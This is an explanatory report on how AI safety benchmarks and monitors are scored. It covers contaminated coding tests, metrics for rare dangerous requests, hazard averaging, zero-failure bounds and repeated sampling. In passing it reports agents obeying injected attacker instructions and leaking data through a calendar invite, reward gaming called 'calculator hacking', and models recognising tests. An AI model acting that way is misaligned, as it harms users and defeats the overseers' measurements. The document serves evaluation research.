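NIST launched its blind-test programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and tasks, developers supply models, and NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the agency posts results for all submitted systems and identifies who submitted them. A developer that submitted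 ten variants would therefore have ten public results, but a developer could still test all ten elsewhere first and submit only the one it expected to do best.

AITE doesn't yet test whether models are safe. Its three tests concern images of quantum devices (641 trials), human genetic variants (10,000 trials) and public safety events (3,000 trials). The last measures whether a model can recognise an emergency in an image, which doesn't show whether the model itself is dangerous. The programme began with results from a single example model, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that performance on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. But the arrangement would suit tests of dangerous capability, because keepers have good reason to hide questions about weapons anyway.

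### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark, covering its design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Keepers should, for instance, define what they are testing, provide working code, discuss the test's limitations and give users a way to report problems. Reviewers scored 24 benchmarks on each criterion, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. The average was 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, and 14 benchmarks reported neither repeated runs nor the uncertainty of their results. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, came last with 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, scored 11.0. All the criteria carry equal weight, so a keeper can gain as much by adding contact details as by defining the concept being tested. The scheme also doesn't assess in depth whether a benchmark measures what it claims to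 measure, known as construct validity.

McGregor and colleagues' BenchRisk method instead estimates how well a benchmark protects its users from wrong conclusions. It lists 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead someone, and 196 mitigations for them. Each failure mode's risk is its severity, between 0 and 1, multiplied by its likelihood, which starts at 1. Each mitigation reduces the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the risk removed.

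For example, one failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. Its severity is 0.8, so the initial risk is also 0.8. AILuminate limits on-demand testing, and the scorers judged that this cuts the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points for the reduction. The scorers add up the points in each of five dimensions and convert the totals to a scale on which 100 means that the keeper has dealt with every known risk.

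Here are some of the results for the 26 benchmarks. Longevity is how well a test keeps its value over time, and correctness concerns bias in its results.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Mean of all five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 61 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 43 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 40 |
| AIRBench (AI safety) | 4 | 33 | 34 |
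| Wordcraft (lowest mean) | 8 | 30 | 13 |

No benchmark outside BenchRisk's top two scored above 28 for longevity, mainly because academic researchers publish their test items so that others can reproduce the results. GPQA scored only 5, but it does well in BetterBench, which rewards public data. Public data helps researchers but makes a test less trustworthy for a customer choosing a chatbot two years later.

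There is reason to treat the ranking with some caution. BenchRisk and AILuminate share authors, and the list of failure modes began with problems that MLCommons had found in an earlier version of AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the benchmarks they scored early. The severities and likelihoods are expert judgments, and when five reviewers scored BBQ separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 mitigations. The maintainers also plan to accept keepers' statements about their mitigations without requiring evidence. A keeper could then raise its score by exaggerating, so a regulator relying on BenchRisk would need to check the statements.

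### Withdrawing a flawed test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests decide whether it works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark to remove faulty ones. SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, which OpenAI also tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

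OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. If they were all impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, barely above the best published score of 80.9%.

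OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini could recite parts of both the fix and the description when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

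OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. It retracted that endorsement less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, after auditing 731 tasks, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Outside assessments are also useful because a developer has a commercial interest in which tests people use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

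In SWE-bench Verified, tests that reject correct solutions make models look less capable, while contamination makes them look more capable. The first fault is the greater worry in a test of dangerous capability, because a low score might lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Contamination is worse in a test of harmful tendencies, because a model that has learned the right responses to the test prompts may behave badly on others.

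Keepers of safety benchmarks should therefore say in advance how they will audit the test for faults and what would make them withdraw it. The audit should include a random sample of passes as well as failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it couldn't show how often the tests accept bad solutions. On a safety benchmark, that kind of error means a dangerous response is recorded as a pass because the grader missed it. If the faults could change a conclusion about safety, the keepers should correct the test under a new version number or retire it, and mark the old scores as unreliable, as SPEC did with the Intel results. They should also audit any replacement before recommending it. If no sound replacement exists, developers should say they have no valid measurement rather than keep citing the old score.

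## How can an average score hide a dangerous failure?

A benchmark with no leaks or faulty items can still give a misleading score, because the metric may average a dangerous failure with many harmless successes. This happens most easily when dangerous cases are rare.

### Rare events

Suppose HearthChat receives 100,000 requests in a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. Hearth wants a monitor, a program that reads each request and flags the dangerous ones for a human reviewer. The simplest metric for a monitor is accuracy, the share of requests it classifies correctly. A monitor that never flags anything is right about the 99,990 harmless requests and wrong about the 10 dangerous ones, so it is 99.99% accurate.

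A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 9 of the 10 dangerous requests but also raises about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Monitor that flags nothing | Monitor with 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | About 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 94.5% |
| Precision | Undefined | 0.9% |

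Accuracy ranks the useless monitor first. Balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivity and the share of harmless requests left alone, reverses the order. But it hides the better monitor's low precision, since fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are right. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show how far precision and balanced accuracy can diverge as positive cases become rarer. With sensitivity fixed at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, cutting the prevalence from 50% to 0.1% lowered precision from 88.9% to 0.8% but left balanced accuracy at 85%. A developer who measures precision on a test set where half the prompts are dangerous will therefore get a much higher figure than its reviewers will see in practice.

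Whether Hearth should use the better monitor depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the counts don't measure. The monitor prevents 9 misses a day but adds 1,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 111 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a reviewer two minutes and a miss could help someone build a weapon, 33 hours of reviewing a day is a small burden by comparison. But if every flag automatically closes an account, Hearth would shut out about 1,000 innocent users a day.

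### Strict thresholds

Most monitors give each request a score and flag those that score above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Baygin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the threshold on 2,000 artificial test cases, a tenth of them positive, assuming that a miss carries 20 times the penalty of a false alarm. The threshold chosen for the best F1 score, a common way to combine precision and sensitivity, caught 78% of the positives and had the highest total penalty, 473.5 units per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of the positives had a penalty of only 274 units, even though nearly two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. They chose all the thresholds on data separate from the test cases. A developer who instead tries many thresholds on the test itself and reports the best one benefits from luck, as does one who picks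 the best of ten variants.

Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, to avoid choosing a threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

A monitor can have a nearly perfect AUC and still be useless at the thresholds reviewers can keep up with. Suppose Hearth's reviewers can check 100 flags a day. A new monitor scores 100 of the 99,990 harmless requests above all 10 dangerous ones, and the rest below them. Its AUC is 1 − (100 ÷ 99,990), or 99.9%. But the reviewers would spend the whole day on the 100 harmless requests and never reach a dangerous one. Hearth can only use thresholds with a false positive rate below about 0.1%, which cover only a thousandth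 of the curve's width.

AUC also does not account for prevalence. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, AUC was 0.866 whether 50% or 1% of cases were positive, but average precision, which summarises precision across the thresholds, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

Privacy researchers ran into this problem several years ago with membership inference attacks, which guess whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Many papers judged these attacks by average accuracy or AUC. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued against both metrics with two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, and A's AUC is also barely better than guessing.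 But A reveals with certainty whether some people's records were in the training data, while B is practically useless.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" shows that an average score can also make an attack look more effective than it is. It tested an attack that guesses an item was in the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. The attack was right 60% of the time against an image classifier, but at a threshold that allowed a 0.1% false positive rate, it identified none of the training images. It could confidently recognise only images that were not in the training data.

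Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting sensitivity at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale so that the strict thresholds are visible. Later work seems to have adopted this approach, though the two papers cited here are too few to show how widely. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a "growing consensus" that average accuracy isn't meaningful for membership inference attacks. *LeakBoost* (2026) follows the convention of reporting results at low false positive rates and treats AUC as supplementary.

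The recommendation needs adjusting for safety monitors, because a single miss could be a disaster, whereas a privacy attacker may not mind missing most of the records. A developer should therefore report the monitor's sensitivity at the false positive rate its reviewers can handle, and how many dangerous requests would get through at that threshold. The test needs plenty of harmless prompts, since with only 1,000, one false alarm is already a rate of 0.1%.

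### Averaging across hazards

A developer can make the same mistake with categories of harm. Suppose a benchmark covers 12 hazards, with 1,000 prompts each, and a tester runs it on three chatbots:

- Chatbot A has a violation rate of 40% on defamation and 1% on each of the other hazards.
- Chatbot B has a violation rate of 4.25% on every hazard.
- Chatbot C has a violation rate of 40% on weapons and 1% on each of the other hazards.

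All three have a mean violation rate of 4.25%, because ((11 × 1%) + 40%) ÷ 12 = 4.25%. Other rules for combining the results give different answers:

| Rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 rates | 4.25% | 4.25% | 4.25% |
| Rate on the worst hazard | 40% | 4.25% | 40% |
| Mean with weapons counted ten times | 2.9% | 4.25% | 19.6% |
| Limit of 2% on weapons | Pass | Fail | Fail |

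A chatbot that often defames people can have the same mean violation rate as one that often helps them make weapons. When all the responses are pooled, the mean also depends on how many prompts each hazard has. If the benchmark had only 100 prompts about weapons, pooling would give chatbot C a violation rate of 1.35%, while averaging the 12 hazards' rates would still give 4.25%. According to Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate's top-level grade pools all the responses. That doesn't change the result, because AILuminate has the same number of prompts for each hazard.

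The unit that a tester counts can also hide failures. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) describes a medical program with nearly perfect sensitivity when testers count voxels, the tiny cubes that make up a 3D scan. The program finds the large lesions, which contain most of the lesion voxels, but misses the small ones entirely. Similarly, if a chatbot explains how to make a poison in one message of a 50-message conversation, only 2% of its messages are unsafe, but the user has the recipe. Habit may explain some poor choices of metric, since organisers of 24% of the 138 image-analysis competitions that Reinke and colleagues examined said they had followed common practice. A sister project, Metrics Reloaded, tries to address this problem.

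Reporting each chatbot's worst hazard rate would expose chatbot C's failures on weapons, but chatbot A would get the same score for defamation, which is less dangerous. The worst rate also depends on how the keepers divide up the hazards. If they merged weapons with three other hazards, C's worst rate would fall from 40% to 10.75%. Chance also tends to raise the worst measured rate. A chatbot with a true rate of 4% on all 12 hazards, tested with 100 prompts on each, would have a worst measured rate of about 7% on average.

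Reporting hazards separately also helps less if the grades are relative, as AILuminate's are. If the reference model violated the standard on 30% of the prompts about a hazard, a chatbot that did so on 40% would have a ratio of 1.33 and get a "Good". Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the hazard grades. AILuminate classifies each violation by its prompt, so if a prompt about defamation led a chatbot to explain a fraud, the violation would count towards defamation.

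Severity weighting lets the tester count weapons more heavily than defamation, but someone has to choose the weights. If weapons counted twice as much as other hazards instead of ten times, chatbot C's score would be 7%, not 19.6%. Even with weighting, good results on mild hazards can offset a bad result on a severe one.

A hard limit prevents this kind of compensation, because a chatbot that fails on weapons fails the test, however well it does elsewhere. But developers get no credit for improving from 1.9% to 0.1%, and grader errors can decide the outcome. Suppose the limit is zero unsafe responses in 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses. A chatbot that never gave an unsafe response would still fail about 63% of the time.

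It is probably best to set a hard limit for each hazard where a single failure could be catastrophic, with people checking the flagged responses, and to publish a rate for every hazard. A developer can report the mean alongside these figures but shouldn't advertise it alone.

### How bad was each failure?

Failures within a single hazard can also differ greatly in severity. A pass/fail grader would count one violation whether a chatbot named a common poison or gave a full recipe for it.

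The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues suggests that few testers record this difference. The researchers searched a preprint library and the papers of major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for titles and abstracts that combined the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They then checked by hand that each paper introduced a relevant benchmark. They studied the benchmarks in batches, stopped finding new practices after 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. One author classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

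Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) relied mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. The sample wasn't random, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, so the exact percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks in general. But 14 out of 210 is so low that a different sample would probably also show that few benchmarks have well-justified severity levels.

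The same problem affects tests of AI agents, which can act as well as write. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) describes two agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions. One saves a note to a private file, and the other gives an outsider permanent access to a sensitive document. An attack success rate counts each as one success. Owiredu-Ashley instead grades each run by the agent's worst action, on a seven-level scale based on whether the action was reversible, affected other people or gave anyone new powers. In a small trial, one defence lowered the attack success rate, but the number of runs at the two worst levels rose from one to three. Chance could easily explain an increase that small.

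Another run from the same trial shows how an attack success rate of zero can be wrong. The defence had removed the agent's email tool, so the agent invited the attacker to a calendar event and passed on the information there. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded no successful attack.

Testers who grade severity have to be careful about averaging the levels, because level 3 isn't necessarily three times as bad as level 1. For their own small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took a clinical scale with levels 0 to 3 and had experts convert the levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten cases at level 1 then count as much as one at level 3, whereas only three would be needed if the raw levels were averaged. The experts could be wrong, but readers can see the weights and try others.

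### Weighting failures by how common they are

Yu and colleagues also propose adjusting benchmark results for how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence.

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to chatbots. Two of the four results printed in the main table don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079 should give a frequency of 0.0015, but the printed value is 0.0115. For sexual content, a refusal rate of 0.848 and a prevalence of 0.0593 should give 0.0090, but the printed value is 0.0012.

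The paper's appendix reveals the cause. There, 0.806 is the refusal rate for sexual content and 0.848 is the rate for violence, so the main table has swapped both the refusal rates and the results for these two categories but left the prevalences in place. The corrected figures are:

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
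| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 1,150 |

The main text repeats the mistake by listing violence, rather than sexual content, as the most frequent category. The general point still holds after the correction, because the model would fail to refuse almost ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones, even though its refusal rates for the two are similar.

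The last column doesn't count harmful responses, though. A model can decline to help without refusing outright, and many real requests about sex or violence are probably milder than the benchmark's prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical.

The formula also gives almost no weight to rare catastrophic requests. Suppose one request in 10 million asks for help making a biological weapon, and a model never refuses. The calibrated frequency is 0.01 per 100,000 requests, compared with 1,150 for sexual content, so a developer who followed the ranking would work on sexual content first. But if the service handled a billion requests a day, it would answer 100 requests about biological weapons every day. WildChat has only about a million requests, so it would probably contain none about biological weapons. The developer might then enter a prevalence of zero, which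 gives a frequency of zero however badly the model behaves. Prevalence can also depend on the model, because people who want to build weapons will move to one that helps them.

Yu and colleagues recognise in their appendix that a rare catastrophe may matter more than frequent mild harm, and suggest multiplying each harm's frequency by its severity. This helps only if someone can estimate the severity. If experts' estimates of the harm from a biological attack differ by a factor of 1,000, the resulting risk estimates will too.

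Even their worked example on copyright shows how a typical case can hide the worst ones. They estimate the annual legal cost to a platform with about 3.6 million requests a year by multiplying the number of requests by the share that look like jailbreaks (1%), the failure rate (0.6%), the share of violations that lead to legal action (0.2%), and a typical court award ($31,591). The result is roughly $10,000. They chose a typical award on purpose, but a few enormous awards pull the average far above it. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread they report, the mean award is about 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000.

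Weighting by exposure can also mix a model's popularity into its safety score. In the mental-health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%, in scenarios about suicide attempts. But GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high, mainly because Yu and colleagues assumed that its platform had 59% of users and Claude's had 3%. The burden estimate might help a health agency decide which company to contact first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the failure rates.

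For these reasons, prevalence weighting is useful for comparing common harms of similar severity. Catastrophic hazards need their own limits, outside the weighted average.

### Counting only responses that are safe and helpful

Whatever weights the tester chooses, a chatbot that refuses every request still gets a perfect safety score. If developers compete on that score, they have a reason to make their models refuse more.

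A separate helpfulness score would expose the chatbot that refuses everything, but two averages can't show whether the same responses are both safe and helpful. Suppose an agent behaves safely on 80 of 100 tasks and completes 80. It may have completed all 80 safely. Or it may have completed only 60 safely, completed another 20 by breaking the rules, and left the remaining 20 unfinished without breaking any.

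A joint metric counts a task as a success only if the agent passes on both. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), which tests agents that use websites, calls this "Completion under Policy" and gives the agent 1 for a task it completes without violating any policy, and 0 otherwise. *SkillHarness* (2026) uses the same metric for agents that operate computers. In the example above, the first agent would score 80% and the second 60%.

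*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with business software, shows why obedience alone isn't enough. On 165 tasks that prohibited certain actions or changes, the models obeyed the prohibitions 84.8% to 95.2% of the time. These figures include tasks that the models failed to finish. Each model's rate of full success was 8.8 to 20 percentage points lower on these tasks than on the 390 tasks without prohibitions. The two sets contain different tasks, so the prohibitions may not have caused the gap.

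Another way to catch an agent that never acts is to test it on pairs of tasks. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) gives agents two versions of each task that differ in one fact, such as whether someone has approved a request. An agent that always goes ahead will break the rules in the risky version, and one that does nothing will fail the harmless version.

Joint scoring is harder for conversations, because helpfulness is a matter of degree. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to helpfulness × safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A dangerous recipe gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. A refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives can score well, because the helpfulness score includes indirect help. But with multiplication, a high score on one measure can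 partly make up for a low score on the other. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a fully safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated the trained models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and reported the share of responses that were safe and the average helpfulness of the safe ones. Readers need both numbers because a model that gave 90 dangerous responses and 10 excellent safe ones would have a very high average helpfulness, since the average covers only the 10.

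A test also shouldn't count every non-refusal as help. A chatbot could reply to a harmless question with a vague, useless paragraph. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a metric called "Useful Compliance", which requires that a response is useful and isn't a refusal.

Joint metrics can hide danger too, because an agent that does nothing and an agent that causes a disaster both score zero. Suppose one agent handles 80% of aircraft emergencies correctly and does something dangerous in the other 20%, while another handles 60% correctly and hands the rest to the pilot. The first has the better joint score, but most passengers would prefer the second. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, avoids this problem by dividing runs into three groups: successful, safe but incomplete, and unsafe.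 Any safety violation puts a run in the unsafe group, even if the agent finishes the task. Reporting all three shares takes only two more numbers than the joint score, and lets readers see whether an agent failed by doing too little or by doing something dangerous.

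## What does it show when a test finds no failures?

Suppose Hearth gives HearthChat 1,000 prompts about weapons, and a careful grader finds no unsafe responses. The measured violation rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher, and the test may have found no failures by chance. The number of prompts determines how high the true rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If a chatbot fails on a share p of prompts and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

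(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. This value of p is the 95% upper bound, and the shortcut 3/n is called the "rule of three". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983.

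Hearth's upper bound is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If people make ten million comparable requests, the test can't rule out 30,000 unsafe responses from HearthChat, though the true number might be zero.

Ruling out lower failure rates takes far more trials. The first three rows below use exact figures from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. The last row uses an estimate from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which is about ordinary software.

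| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 10 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | 0.01 |

A single failure in 1,000 trials would raise Hearth's bound to about 0.47%. The textbook margin of error doesn't work when a test finds no failures. It depends on √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the measured rate, so a measured rate of zero gives a margin of zero, which would imply that HearthChat never fails. The formula is also misleading, though less so, for small tests with only a few failures. Kaur recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact probabilities and gives the 3/n bound when there are no failures.

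The 95% means that a chatbot with a rate of 0.3% would still pass one such test in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that HearthChat's rate is below 0.3%. Retesting until a clean result appears exploits luck, much as picking the best of several variants does. In 14 tests with new prompts, a chatbot with a 0.3% rate would have a better than even chance of at least one clean result.

Clean results are also weaker evidence about rarer harms. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to pass without a failure as one with a rate of 1%. But a model with a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to pass as one with a rate of 0.1%, so a clean result barely helps tell them apart. For hazards too rare to test at any feasible size, Kaur recommends that developers say so and rely on other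 evidence.

### Related items

Hearth's 1,000 prompts probably aren't 1,000 independent trials. Benchmark writers often make many prompts from one template, and a chatbot that handles one version safely will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this with the "design effect", the bottom half of this fraction:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If Hearth used 40 templates with 25 prompts each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. If ρ is 1, Hearth effectively has only 40 trials and the bound is about 7%. These bounds are approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly. Hearth can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures,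 because all the results are the same. It would have to assume a value or take one from tests of similar models.

When a test does find failures, the equivalent correction is a clustered standard error, which treats each template, rather than each prompt, as an independent unit. If 5% of Hearth's prompts failed, the ordinary standard error would be 0.7 percentage points. With a design effect of 3.4, the clustered standard error would be about 1.3 points.

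Repeated responses to one prompt are related too. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. For four prompts, the model gave at least one response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful.

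### The test and the wider class of tasks

A tester also has to decide which questions a score covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which covers all the similar questions that could have been in it.

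Suppose a model always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and we would learn nothing new by running the test again. But its generalized accuracy is uncertain, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. Similarly, if HearthChat always gave the same response to the same prompt, its failure rate on Hearth's prompts would be exactly zero, and the 0.3% bound would apply only to similar prompts outside the test.

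Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the usual error formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider class of questions) but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test's own questions but not on the wider class. A developer that claims its model is safer in general needs to show a significant difference on the wider class.

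The researchers also used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data. They also separate differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems, but they were less consistent across repeated runs of the same logic problem. Extra runs would therefore do more to make the logic score precise, while new questions would do more for the table score.

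### Real users and attackers

Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. If users' requests differ from the test questions, a result with no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate in real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

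OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying conversations from ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three models, and these 60 forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

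However, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. The same automated graders produced both the forecasts and the later rates, so a kind of misbehaviour that they always missed would not count as a forecasting error.

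Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their requests. Suppose HearthChat gives weapons advice only when a request contains a strange phrase that appears in one ordinary request in ten million. A random test would almost certainly miss this failure, but an attacker who discovered the phrase would succeed every time and could share it with others.

Testers can hire skilled attackers to look for such phrases, but 100 attempts by one expert aren't 100 independent trials, because each attempt builds on the last. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. How much a failed campaign shows depends on how well the method distinguishes risky models from acceptable ones. If it would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by nine. If the rate for risky models is still 90% but the rate for acceptable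 ones is 85%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. Testers can estimate the success rate against risky models by trying the method on a model they know to be dangerous, but according to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports the result.

### Models that recognise a test

Adding more prompts doesn't make a clean result more informative if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test and it recognises the added prompts as one. Suppose HearthChat recognises 900 of Hearth's 1,000 prompts as a test and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 100 are evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 3%, not 0.3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the clean result sets no upper bound.

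*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a third-party evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that the results were unreliable. By contrast, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often express a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions can't establish whether it knew it was being tested.

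Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. But requests that could lead to a catastrophe are rare in ordinary conversations, and the researchers still consider traditional tests crucial for those.

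### Many attempts

A low failure rate can still be dangerous if people keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous response, the chance of at least one dangerous response in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable response to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The grader may have wrongly flagged some harmless responses, and such errors also accumulate over 10,000 responses.

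Researchers use two metrics for repeated attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success, then

- pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time, is pᵏ.

| Chance per attempt | At least once in 10 | Every time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | 2.8% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90.4% |

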